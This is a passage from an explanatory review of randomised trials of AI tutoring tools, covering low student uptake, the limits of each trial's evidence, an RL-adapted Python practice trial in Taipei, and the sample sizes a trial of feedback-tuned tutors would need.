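Bartanen's main objection is that few students used the assistant. About 15% of those with access tried it at least once, and around 40% of those who tried it had only one session. If the assistant affected only its users, a drop of 0.29 standard deviations across all students would mean an average drop of about 1.9 standard deviations (0.29 ÷ 0.15) among users. Occasional questions to a chatbot are very unlikely to cause a drop that large, which would take a student from the middle of the class to roughly the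 bottom 3%.

Access could also affect students who never open the assistant. An instructor might change the course, for example, or students might take the assistant as permission to use other chatbots. Differences between the instructors may also explain the results. There were only 30 instructors, 15 with the assistant and 15 without, and each influences both the grades and how many online activities students can take part in. Random assignment balances such differences on average, but with so few instructors, a substantial imbalance can remain.

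Course grades are also a weaker measure of learning than a common exam taken without AI, because they can include homework and depend on how an instructor marks. The trial is therefore a reason to check how the rest of a course changes when a university adds an assistant. It provides almost no evidence on whether a tutor that guides students improves their learning.

### Students who hardly use their tutors

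Low use is a common problem in schools as well. *Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, reports two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor for elementary-school students. One group worked with the AI alone, and the other also had a person in the room whose job was to keep them engaged, not to teach. Although the schools had set aside time for the sessions, nearly half of the students left to work alone never used the tutor. LA School Report puts average use at about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, although students were supposed to use it for an hour a week.

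Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, is designed to ask questions instead of giving answers. According to LA School Report, Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low randomly assigned students in Hamilton County to have access to it during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. In Adak and colleagues' summary of the result, long-term access did not automatically lead to substantive tutoring. In 2024, Khan Academy's founder, Salman Khan, called AI tutoring the biggest positive transformation in the history of education, but in April 2026 he said it had been a "non-event" for many students, according to Cardoso-Silva's *Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?* (2026).

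If few students in a trial use a tutor, the trial can't show whether the tutor teaches well. Suppose a tutor raises its users' scores by 0.2 standard deviations, but only 15% of students use it. The average for the whole group rises by 0.03 standard deviations, which would be hard to detect even in a large trial. The result would be a fair estimate of what a school gains by buying access, but a developer could easily mistake it for evidence that the tutor's questions don't work.

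Comparing students who use a tutor regularly with those who don't can't reliably show whether it helps, because the groups may differ in other ways. *Same researcher, opposite results*, by the education journalist Jill Barshay (2026), describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor available to 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. But the regular users may have been more motivated, so the study can't show that Goblins caused the difference.

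In Goblins, teachers chose the problems, and students could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher. About half the students reached two problems a week, which is an unusually high share. Barshay cites a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use educational software as much as its makers recommend. But only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation.

These figures matter for tuning because training can change only what the tutor does once a student is talking to it. A chatbot that waits for questions depends on students knowing they need help and wanting it enough to ask. Eedi and NUMI avoided much of this problem by starting the help automatically after a mistake.

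### Reinforcement learning that chooses the problems

In one trial, reinforcement learning improved students' scores on an exam taken without AI, but the researchers used it to adapt the practice problems, not to train the tutor's replies. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* describes a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, whose prompt told it to avoid giving answers until a student had made a substantial effort. The researchers randomly assigned students to either a fixed series of practice problems or a series that the reinforcement learning algorithm adapted to each student.

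The algorithm estimated how well a student had mastered the topic from signs such as the number of serious attempts at a problem and the quality of the student's conversation with the chatbot. It then simulated many possible series of problems, chose the one that should lead to the best performance, and gave the student the first problem from that series. After each problem, it updated its estimate and planned again.

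At the end of the course, students took a written exam without digital devices. Those given the adapted problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the other group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.28. The estimated gain was 0.22 standard deviations for beginners and close to zero for students who already knew some Python. The analysis included 770 of the 1,047 participants, because the researchers excluded students who dropped out and some others. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

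The adapted problems also changed how students used the chatbot, even though both groups had the same one. A language model rated their conversations as more productive, with more requests for explanations and fewer for answers. Students in both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the researchers' analysis suggests that those with adapted problems learned more because they spent longer on them and made more attempts. That analysis is weaker evidence than the exam result because students' effort wasn't randomly assigned.

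This trial tests a learned teaching decision separately from the rest of the tutor, and it is useful evidence that such a decision can help people. It can't show whether training the tutor's conversation would help too. It suggests that a simpler way to get students to reason in conversation is to give them a problem hard enough to be worth discussing but not so hard that they ask for the answer.

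### Which results bear on feedback tuning

The trials differ in how much they can say about feedback-tuned models:

| Trial | What differed between groups | Main outcome | Relevance to feedback tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM in UK schools | Hints, a human tutor, or a human supervising a tuned model | First question of the next unit, usually without help | Some, but no untuned model for comparison |
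| Eedi's larger trial | Standard help, a human tutor, or a supervised AI | Standardised maths test | Limited, for the same reason |
| Guided Learning in Sierra Leone | A programme with a partly tuned model, or a control group | Maths scores | Limited, because it tests the whole programme |
| GPT Base and GPT Tutor in Turkey | Unrestricted help, hints, or no AI | Exam without AI | Indirect, through the value of limiting help |
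| Physics at Harvard | An AI lesson or a class | Test after each lesson | None |
| NUMI in Tennessee | The same platform with or without an AI tutor | Class test a week later without the tutor | Indirect, through the value of guided help after mistakes |
| University of Maryland | Access to an assistant that usually answered directly | Course grades | None |
| Python in Taipei | Adapted or fixed practice problems | Exam without devices | None for the tutor's replies |

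None of these trials used TutorRL or Eduardo, so those tutors' gains have been shown only with a simulated student. The trials in Turkey and Tennessee make it plausible that a tutor that withholds answers and guides students after mistakes could help real learners, but prompts and program rules, not only training, can produce that behaviour.

A direct test of tuning against a good prompt would have to be much larger than the first LearnLM trial, which had 376 answers from sessions with human tutors and 328 from sessions with LearnLM. Suppose tuning raised success on the next unit's first question from 60.7% to 66.2%, the same gap as between human tutors and supervised LearnLM. Researchers would need about 1,200 independent answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold. If the benefit were half as large, they would need about 4,800 from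 each group.

A platform like Eedi's could run a trial large enough to show whether tuning a model helps students learn, since its current trial involves more than 15,000 students. Researchers could give some students the tuned model and others its untuned base model, with the same prompt and no supervisor editing the messages, then compare how the two groups do on a test some weeks later. Students would take the test without the tutor, and it would cover the topics they had discussed.
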